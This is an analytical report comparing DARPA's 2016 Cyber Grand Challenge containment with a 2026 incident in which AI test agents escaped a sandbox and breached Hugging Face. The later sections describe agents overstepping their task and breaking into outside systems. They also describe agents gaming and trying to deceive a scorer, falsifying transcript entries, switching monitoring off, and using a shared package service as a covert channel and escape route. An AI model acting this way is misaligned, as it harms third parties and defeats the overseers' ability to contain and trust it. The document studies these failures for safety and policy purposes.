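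| OpenAI, September 2026 | Work out how 262 binaries operate without their source code | Four attempts at each | GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7 per cent |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | Attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges with no planted flaws | No public internet access | GPT-6 Astra solved 86, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Turn published Firefox security fixes into exploits before users receive the update | The downloadable model GLM-5.3 | Working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each |

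Based on this evidence, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. A model can meet that threshold by developing, without human intervention, exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems (those with extra protection against attack). In Irregular's tests, Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not defeat any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. Test conditions may explain some of the difference between these results and OpenAI's, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of subagents (further agents working under the main one).

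The ranges lack some obstacles an intruder would face in a real company. In July 2026 AISI noted that they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and the models that solved it found routes AISI had not planned. But because AISI disabled the models' safeguards, the result shows their underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

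### Differences that matter for control

In 2016 the machines attacked programs written for DECREE, a deliberately small operating system that DARPA had built for the contest, so their exploits were of little use anywhere else. Language-model agents learn to attack ordinary software, and the barriers that confine them are also ordinary software. OpenAI tested its models on 22 targets modelled on components of its internal systems, including programs that control outgoing connections. Astra got through ten and GPT-5.6 Sol got through one, though OpenAI points out that such components have further layers of protection around them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a review prompted by that incident, found that Claude models had entered the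 real systems of three organisations during cyber tests.

An agent can also take far more actions than a 2016 machine, which could send the referee only a proof, a patch or a network filter. An agent with a command line can run any command that its permissions allow, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Each useful tool adds to what it can do. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber test because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems outside their task.

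The 2016 machines followed policies that their builders had written in code, whereas a language-model agent receives its goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a second way for a model to reach the Critical level is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from "only a high level desired goal". A one-sentence goal cannot list every unacceptable step, so whether the agent stays within the intended limits depends partly on how it interprets the request.

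Knowledge from outside the task makes an agent's route even harder to predict. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was given a description of a known flaw in a browser component and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw, which the task had not mentioned, and used it to reach the goal. Disconnecting an agent from the internet does not remove what the model learned in training. That knowledge also extends beyond hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model, offered with two sets of safeguards, that designed three working electronic devices and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

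Developers can also run many copies of an agent at once and let them exchange information. Mayhem's components already shared test cases, but its builders had decided what kinds of data the components could exchange. Copies of a language-model agent can exchange anything that can be written as text, including plans, partial findings and requests for help. If one copy finds a way past a barrier, the others may soon be able to use it, and a supervisor who checks each copy separately could miss what they are doing together.

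### Are agents only faster versions of the old tools?

The AI Cyber Challenge gives some support to the view that language models have merely sped up older methods. Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the contest's 63 flaws ordinary fuzzing could find without language models. They allowed up to six hours for each test program that feeds inputs to the software, repeated the experiment three times, and found 34 of the flaws. They conclude that a system combining fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it ran reliably.

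But fuzzing found only four of the 23 flaws in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow elaborate rules, compared with 30 of the 40 in C programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java. More time or better starting inputs might have let fuzzing find some of these. Still, 15 of the 22 were in tasks where a model could read a recent change to the code and reason about what it had broken. Two teams also used an older technique for steering a fuzzer towards chosen parts of a program, but in these tasks it found nothing that the other teams had missed.

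Language models were weaker when reaching a flaw required exact calculation. Some of the flaws that both the finalists and plain fuzzing missed required an input to pass through several encryption steps. The models made small errors that accumulated across these steps, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having conventional tools check each one.

Agents' speed can matter even where they only do familiar work. A skilled person could already work out from a published security fix which flaw it repaired. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, a downloadable model went on to build a working exploit for about $1,000. If attackers can do this routinely, defenders have less time to distribute a patch.

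The objection is weakest against agents that attack whole networks. A fuzzer cannot decide which computer in a network to approach next, as the models had to do in Zero Energy. Agents still rely on older tools. OpenAI gave Astra debuggers and disassemblers, which turn a binary into readable instructions, but Astra decided when to use them and what to try afterwards.

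## Isolation in 2016: a closed network and a purpose-built operating system

DARPA contained the seven machines in two ways. It ran them on what its rules called a "closed, monitored network" (DARPA, 2014), with no network connection to the outside world. It also had them attack only programs written for DECREE, an operating system it had created for the contest. If an exploit had crossed the air gap, it would have had no DECREE programs in ordinary use to attack.

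### The air gap and the disc robot

In its published answers to teams' questions, DARPA let finalists choose between bringing their own hardware, provided it fitted into one standard rack, and using a system the agency supplied. Communications of the ACM reports that in the final, all seven teams' systems ran on DARPA's computers, which stood on the stage. This gave every team the same processing power. It presumably also meant that the organisers didn't have to inspect seven unfamiliar racks for hidden communication devices.

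DARPA had removed the teams' cable the day before, but it could not seal the stage completely because the spectators' screens needed data from inside the game. The only data link across the gap was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. Over a network cable, a program can try something, read the reply within milliseconds and try again, whereas a disc crosses only when the robot moves it. As long as no disc came back, a machine that had put an exploit on one could not have detected whether it worked or sent further commands.

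The discs probably carried exploits all day, because the software that turned the game into pictures starts from a full record of each round, including the machines' patched programs and their proofs of vulnerability. MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps an archive of this software. Nobody outside had reason to worry about the exploits, since they worked only against DECREE programs.

DARPA and others mostly explained the air gap as a way to keep people from getting in. Its purpose was to prevent tampering, according to Communications of the ACM, and to enforce autonomy, according to the referees' instructions. An entry in DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*, posted during the final, describes an electrician's surprise at having to leave all the cabling in view, since hotel events usually hide it. The organisers wanted the audience to see that the machines had no secret electrical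 or digital inputs.

Pellerin, reporting for the Defense Department's news service, quotes Walker as saying that the qualifier was "executed live on the internet", with the teams' machines wherever the teams kept them. Those machines only analysed programs and did not attack opponents, so the risk was smaller. Still, DARPA evidently did not think a cyber reasoning system always needed an air gap.

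The gap also did not separate the machines from one another. Whenever a machine put a patched program into service, its rivals received a copy to study. After the qualifier, one team complained to DARPA that some competitors' patched programs disrupted its analysis software. The team conceded that the participation agreement allowed this but asked for protection in the final, and DARPA refused. DARPA did prevent the contest's programs from opening network connections, so a patched program could not connect back to the machine that had written it.

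### What seven system calls allow

A running program can do arithmetic and rearrange its own memory, but it cannot read a disk, send a message or start another program by itself. It has to request each of these from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. DARPA built DECREE on Linux, a widely used operating system with more than 300 system calls, but DECREE has only seven. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues list the nearest Linux equivalent of each, and the last column of the table applies the seven calls to the library's note program.

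| DECREE call | Linux equivalent | Possible use in the note program |
|---|---|---|
| receive | recv | Read a request |
| transmit | send | Send a note back |
| fdwait | select | Wait for the next request |
| allocate | mmap | Obtain memory for a long note |
| deallocate | munmap | Release that memory |
| random | getrandom | Pick a number to identify the exchange |
| terminate | exit | Stop |

No call on this list opens a file, starts another program or makes a new connection. DECREE also started a fresh copy of a program for each connection and removed it when the connection ended. Copies could not share memory or storage, so the library's program would have lost every note when the reader disconnected.

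These limits also restrict an attacker. On Linux, someone who takes full control of the note program can do whatever the system permits that program to do, which may include reading the library's other files or contacting its other computers. An exploit with the same degree of control on DECREE could still use only the seven calls, which limited it to reading out the secret flag, sending nonsense or stopping the program.

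The short list of system calls also shaped the attacking tools. A symbolic execution engine does not run a program normally, so it needs a model of each system call. The model for "receive", for example, records that a stretch of memory now holds unknown bytes chosen by the sender. A model for opening a file would also have to cover whether the file exists, who may read it and what it contains. Writing hundreds of such models is tedious, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues count it among the biggest engineering problems in building a cyber reasoning system. An engine with models for only the seven DECREE calls could not get past any other call in an ordinary program until a person wrote a model for it.

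DECREE also simplified programs in other ways. Its programs used their own file format, with a single starting point. Each contained all its code in one package, whereas an ordinary program often loads shared libraries as it starts. DECREE programs had no threads, which are parallel strands of work inside one program, and no signals, which the kernel uses to interrupt a program. They could not run on an ordinary computer unless someone first installed DECREE.

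Much of the underlying system was ordinary. DARPA chose the 32-bit Intel x86 processor design to let as many people as possible take part. The people who wrote the programs used C-family languages and planted memory errors of the kinds listed in a public catalogue of real software weaknesses. A reader's name that is too long for its space overwrites neighbouring memory on DECREE just as it would on an office computer.

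DECREE's kernel was also ordinary. DARPA described DECREE as a layer over an open-source system that kept receiving security fixes from developers around the world. The limit of seven system calls therefore depended on the Linux code and Intel chips underneath, and DARPA did not assume that these were secure. It reserved the right to keep securing the kernel during the final, listed attacks on memory and hardware among the threats, and planned for the possibility that a machine's input would crash the kernel.

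### Research, measurement and safety

DARPA said that it wanted to make the research manageable. In the summary of his 2015 talk, Walker promised to cover DECREE's "accessibility to program analysis". A longer statement survives in a personal blog post, amerdreamduh's *DARPA's automated internet disinfectant* (2014), which reproduces DARPA's description of the system, partly in paraphrase. The description lists simplicity as the first of three features and says that having few system calls makes it easier for a tool to identify a program's input and output. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, who had to build such a tool, agree that the design removed much tedious work.

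DARPA's most explicit reason for making DECREE incompatible with everything else was fair measurement. It told the teams that the programs would match no known operating system and use no known communication protocol. A machine could not rely on facts about real software that its builders had stored in it, and had to analyze each program itself. In slides for prospective teams in November 2013, DARPA summed up the approach as "Authentic Skills, Synthetic Software". The analysis problems would be real, but each program would be new and appear only once.

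Measurement also required repeatable results. Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the human tournament at DEF CON, compares a DECREE program to a pure mathematical function. Given the same starting conditions and inputs, it should execute the same instructions and produce the same output every time. The group says this is why the programs could not open files, whose contents might differ between runs.

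The random numbers had to be beyond suspicion because they determined the secret flag data and the test schedule. DARPA calculated them from a phrase supplied by each finalist and one of its own. It published a cryptographic hash of its phrase a week before the teams' deadline, so it could not change the phrase after seeing theirs.

The evidence for a safety motive is weaker. When DARPA (2014) released DECREE that June, it described the system as "incompatible with any other software in the world" and said it aimed to provide a "safe research and experimentation environment". It did not explain what it meant by "safe", which could refer to the public or just to the researchers' own computers. The text on amerdreamduh's blog goes a little further and lists incompatibility as a feature in its own right. DECREE programs shared no code or protocols with real software, so, according to the text,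 automation research done on DECREE was incompatible with "the software that runs our world".

Others stated the safety argument more directly. Lemos, reporting on the release for the technology magazine eWeek, wrote that DECREE software would not run on production systems and so could not escape into the wild. He attributed this to DARPA without quoting it. On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an essay saying that DARPA had built the system partly to make the contestants' work easier and partly so that their tools would need significant changes before anyone could use them on real software. The EFF cited no source for this intention, though it mentioned conversations with people close to the contest about a different matter.

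DARPA probably did have safety in mind, since it chose the word itself and Lemos's account appeared at the time. But it might well have chosen the same design without that motive. For a fair contest, DARPA needed DECREE programs to be so different from real software that stored knowledge of real software would be useless against them, and that difference would also make exploits for DECREE programs useless against real software.

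### How the incompatibility wore away

DARPA published DECREE's source code, and anyone could install the system on an ordinary computer with free virtual-machine software, which imitates a separate computer inside an existing one. From 2014, DARPA also released the source code of more than 100 contest programs.

Three days before the final, Trail of Bits announced that it had made these contest programs run without DECREE. According to the company's *Your tool works better than mine?*, it wanted a common test for tools that find flaws. Real applications do not come with a complete list of their bugs, so nobody can say what share a tool has missed. The contest programs came with known flaws, inputs that triggered them and tests of normal behaviour. They included games, image processors and content management systems, which made them more realistic than the short snippets in older test collections.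 But "the real world doesn't run on DECREE", the company wrote, and researchers were unlikely to adopt the programs if they had to install an unfamiliar operating system first.

Two interns did most of the porting (adapting software to run on another system). The company found a good, simple method after several attempts. It replaced each of the seven calls with the equivalent on Linux or OS X, Apple's desktop system, then made small repairs so that other compilers would accept the code.

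The port moved the targets to ordinary computers, but not the attacking machines. A deliberately flawed game running on Linux is no danger to anyone. The port mattered because people could now develop an attack tool on an ordinary system and test it on the contest's own problems. Moving a tool out of DECREE took more work than moving a target program, because the tool had to handle hundreds of system calls, while the port had needed only seven replacements.

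In 2016 that difference still offered some protection. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016) explained that DEF CON's human tournament would use DECREE programs that year because the winning machine would be playing. In other years the players faced a wide range of formats. The organisers found it easier to move all the human teams onto the machine's system than to expect the machine to handle theirs. Two years later Shoshitaishvili and colleagues still thought the prototypes would struggle with real software.

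Yet most of what they had built was not specific to DECREE. Mechanical Phish had about 100,000 lines of the team's own code, and roughly 70,000 of them belonged to angr, the analysis framework that contained its symbolic engine. The team made angr much faster and more reliable while preparing for the contest, and reports that other laboratories and companies around the world then used the improved version. Brumley, whose team built Mayhem, wrote in 2018 that he wanted computers to check phone apps, home routers and the safety systems in cars because human experts could not keep up. He noted that a new app reached the Apple and Google stores every 13 seconds.

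In 2016, the EFF asked what would happen if later rounds of the contest targeted commonplace software. DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, targeted such software. By then the agency wanted tools that worked on real code, so incompatibility with ordinary software would have defeated the purpose.

### Which barrier depended on narrow machines

DECREE's protection depended almost entirely on the machines being too specialized to work on other systems. It delayed the spread of the methods by roughly as long as skilled people needed to adapt the tools, and that delay shrinks as adapting tools gets easier. A language-model agent can write much of the missing code itself. More importantly, its training has already given it extensive knowledge of Linux, browsers and office networks, even if its targets run on a purpose-built system like DECREE.

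DECREE also didn't contain the hacking systems themselves, only the programs they attacked and defended. Mechanical Phish ran on ordinary servers under Kubernetes, a common tool for managing groups of computers, and needed special arrangements to run DARPA's DECREE tools there. Nothing about DECREE would have stopped Mechanical Phish from attacking those servers, but its builders had given it no means of doing so. An agent with a command line on the same servers would have the means, even if its official targets ran on an unusual operating system.

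The air gap depended much less on the machines' limits, because a program without a cable or a radio link has no network route out, however capable it is. An air gap is less practical today. Each 2016 machine fitted in a rack and needed nothing from outside during the final, whereas the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge had to stay connected to outside companies' language models. To put an agent behind an air gap, its operators would have to run the model on computers inside the isolated network and do without live web access and any other outside service.

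Even the air gap depended on the machines' narrow abilities, because discs carried their output across it. DARPA could let that output leave the stage during the final, and promise to put all the software the machines wrote on a public server permanently, because it was harmless to ordinary computers. If the machines had been able to attack the software that read the discs, the robot that moved the discs would have given them a slow route out. Operators of agents with that ability would have to treat every file that leaves as a possible attack, and could not simply publish the results afterwards.

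## Isolation in 2026: how agents left a test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in a test environment that had no air gap. The agents were in separate compartments with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through a service inside the company's network. They first used that service to communicate with each other, and later to get out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download.

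### The intended design

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to confine the program inside it. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that every test run had its own sandbox, with a command line and other ordinary tools. The company set network limits to suit each task. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, and others could read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

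Agents that write code also need software packages, the ready-made components that programmers normally download from public collections. OpenAI did not want its agents to contact those collections directly, so it ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its research network. When an agent asked for a package, the service could fetch it from outside and keep a copy. The agents worked in closed environments that shared this connection to the outside, so they stayed isolated only as long as the service did nothing except supply packages.

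Many sandboxes used the same package service and, until July, the same login. The service could therefore connect the sandboxes to each other and to the internet, and OpenAI had not intended either connection.

OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' agents work under. It switched off the classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. The only remaining safeguard was the isolation of the test environment, which OpenAI (2026) called "highly isolated" in its first public account, on 21 July.

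### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Each task names a software flaw and asks the agent to capture a flag. The instructions tell the agent to use only the named flaw and warn that any other route will fail.

Some flaws cannot be exploited. The library's note program, for instance, might read too many characters from memory but discard the extra ones before replying, so an attacker could not use the mistake to obtain another reader's note. OpenAI let METR, an outside research group, study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent whose task involved this kind of flaw, in a program that discarded everything the faulty code produced.

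According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible in this sense. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent. An impossible task should have no correct answers, so either the creators' estimate is too high or models have obtained some correct answers by a route the task did not allow. The unsolved tasks still mattered, because they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

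OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to this model and about five per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

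### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs of trouble came during training. On 8 May OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent was missing a file and left a note in the service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did this with the login OpenAI had given them, without exploiting anything.

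By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, helped by information on the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. The company's account lists no repair to the service until July.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. The staff who responded traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. They still advised that the run did not have to stop.

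Agents kept using the service so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July. When staff investigated on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account and commands that agents had installed. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' logins. By 6 July OpenAI was running a rebuilt copy that didn't have the shared login and blocked the known route to administrator rights. It reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

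OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Yet the staff who handled the June alert had identified the board, and another team had seen it in May. The company had enough information to treat the outage as a containment failure, but it had not reached the people making the decisions. They repaired the service and gave it back to the agents while it was still connected to the outside.

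### Out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face

OpenAI's researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's earliest transcripts start at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first successful contact with an outside website to six minutes past midnight. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around the block by exploiting a flaw in the package service, which it was allowed to use. Neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about the flaw.

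A new message board had appeared on 8 July. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that used it by the end of 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work. One with a large budget of computing time sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. METR believes that by cooperating, the agents achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

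Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent discovered a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of the company's own credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's production computers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

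OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Outside Hugging Face, the agents stored files in a stranger's account on another service. They also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, to use as a base, but they did not compromise Modal's own systems.

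About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One decided to continue anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back from particular steps, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it amounted to manipulation. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

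Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company said an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion, and that it had reconstructed more than 17,000 events. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

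OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert, about OpenAI's own network, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used the keys to regain administrator rights and then spread through part of the research infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

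The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

In that announcement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, instead cites the company as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's detailed timeline partly supports both accounts. The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own tool, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI needed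 Hugging Face's evidence to recognise its agents' part in it.

### Two accounts of what the agents wanted

In its first announcement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. Its August report gives the same explanation and treats the attack as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

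METR thinks most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had less need for an answer key. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might have records showing how it worked.

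As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. If METR is right about the motive, much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It classified the main motive as interest in the scorer for about 60 agents and interest in solutions or attempts for about 30. METR had no time to check these classifications closely. It also warns that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want to see another's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it.

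METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents could already generate flags two days before the attack started. OpenAI's explanation still describes a substantial minority of the agents, and it covers nearly all of them if "a solution" means any way of passing. The difference matters for test design. Keeping the answers offline would remove the reason to attack for an agent that is only looking for answers, but an agent trying to understand the test might attack any organisation that could conceivably hold a clue. Some agents even hoped that Hugging Face was hosting part of the test, and METR could not find out why.

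OpenAI also looked for causes in the models' training, which had already reinforced the behaviour that the agents repeated in July. The company found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing the systems around them or using improvised channels to collaborate, and that probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Part of this training took place while the earlier message board and the route to the internet were still open.

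### How much METR could check

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, although OpenAI supplied computing credits they valued at about $400,000. They praised OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming, but the company had a good deal of control over the inquiry. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts it provided began on 7 July or later. The terms excluded the events of May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the quality of its safeguards and its response to the incident. METR therefore did not assess the decision of 27 June to let the run continue, and the only public explanation of that decision is OpenAI's.

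OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR also says that while drafting and negotiating the text, its staff considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their findings.

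Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. Agents had also falsified entries in about seven per cent of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR found were only small and obvious tests.

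Despite these weaknesses, the figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The breakdown of motives is less reliable because it rests on an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

### Shared services as a gap in isolation

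Unlike the air gap of 2016, OpenAI's isolation depended on software, and it could fail if the agents found one serious flaw in any service they were allowed to reach. The agents found several such flaws in one service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew of on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back online within two days because the service was still connected to the internet.

Sharing the service also undid the separation between sandboxes. Contact between the machines had hardly mattered in 2016, when none of them could propose an alliance, but the agents of 2026 could. Testing a single agent in its own sandbox would therefore have given a poor idea of what the whole group could do.

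An air gap would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been less convenient. OpenAI could have copied a fixed collection of packages into the test network and then disconnected it. Some tasks would then have lacked a file they needed, as happened in May, and agents first probed the package service because files were missing. Tighter isolation can make more tasks impossible and so give agents more reason to attack the boundary. Before disconnecting a test network, its operators would need to check that it contains everything the agents need to complete their tasks.

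### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and had stopped all work with the internal research model by 25 July. It also rebuilt much of the research environment. The table compares its emergency measures with the longer-term plans in its August report.

| Weakness | Emergency measure in July | Longer-term plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect routes to the internet | Deny all outbound traffic from the sandboxes at first | Allow only approved destinations, and limit high-risk runs to a cached web service |
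| Shared package service | Block access, then remove the service from the sandbox environment | Isolate, restrict or replace other services that agents can reach |
| Sandboxes that agents could break out of | Run every task in a small virtual machine | Add two independent layers of network control |
| Late detection | Stop the affected runs and lock away the model | Monitor agents' written reasoning during training and tests |

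Denying traffic by default reverses the old approach by requiring someone to justify each connection before it exists. But the plan keeps a cached web service, which is the same kind of arrangement that failed, a shared program with a connection to the outside. Agents had misused OpenAI's web cache in May to set up relays on Hugging Face. OpenAI is adding more monitoring and separate firewalls around the approved connections, so an agent would have to defeat several controls instead of one. The isolation is much stronger than before but still far from an air gap.

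OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. However, the staff who received the June alert understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. The company now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

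The company also points out that customers' agents work under safeguards that the July agents lacked. In its preliminary experiments, restoring its coding product's standing instructions and software cut attempts to compromise outside systems to less than one per cent of the earlier rate. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for tests of full ability, which have to run without some of these safeguards. Even a few remaining attackers could still matter, because a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in that attack, up to seven would have remained.

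### Investigations and the California lawsuit

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August about the agents' escape. On 24 August Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI for information. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". By then, OpenAI had said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

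California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its way of testing models is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing, plus any profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants court orders forcing the company to change its practices. These could affect OpenAI more than the fines, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

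Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI describes a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own chronology gives Bonta's claim considerable support. Agents had reached the internet through the package service by late May, and some used exposed Hugging Face logins that month. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of the package service. The size of the July attack was harder to predict, and OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

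The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. California says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It also says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

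## The referee: limited actions and checks on every submission

The seven machines of 2016 attacked one another only through the referee. When a machine found a flaw in a rival's software, it wrote a program to exploit the flaw and uploaded that program to the referee, which ran it. In *CGC Monitor*, a talk about the contest's safeguards, Thompson and Vidas call this a brokered game. They explain that in older contests, players might plug into the same network switch and connect directly to an opponent's server.

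DARPA apparently settled on this design while planning the contest. Its 2014 rules still described a machine that would administer its own server and connect to the other finalists' servers, but machines could do neither in the final. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which used the same format at DEF CON the same year as the final, explains that players in an attack-and-defence contest usually get a privileged account on their server, so they can replace programs and stop misbehaving processes. Under DARPA's format, they could only upload files and read the results.

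### A round of the game

A machine could upload a replacement program (a patched version of one of the contest's programs), a network filter (rules for blocking or altering traffic on its way to a program) or a proof of vulnerability. The organisers ran all of these on their own equipment, with separate computers for each team's programs and for the attacks on them. Two cables connected a machine to this equipment, one for uploads and results and the other for a one-way copy of the traffic reaching the machine's programs.

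Legitimate Business Syndicate gives an example of the timing. The same timing would apply to the library's note program. In round 16 one team uploads a proof aimed at another team's copy of a program and asks the referee to run it ten times a round, the maximum. The referee starts running it in round 17. The defending team spots the attack in its copy of the traffic and uploads a patched program in round 20. In round 21 the program is out of service, and every other team can download the patched version and study it. The patch takes effect in round 22.

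DARPA also used the round of waiting to inspect the upload. Its published answers to the teams set these limits:

| Submission | Largest file | When it took effect | What the machine got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement program | 50 megabytes | Two rounds later | Test results and measurements of performance |
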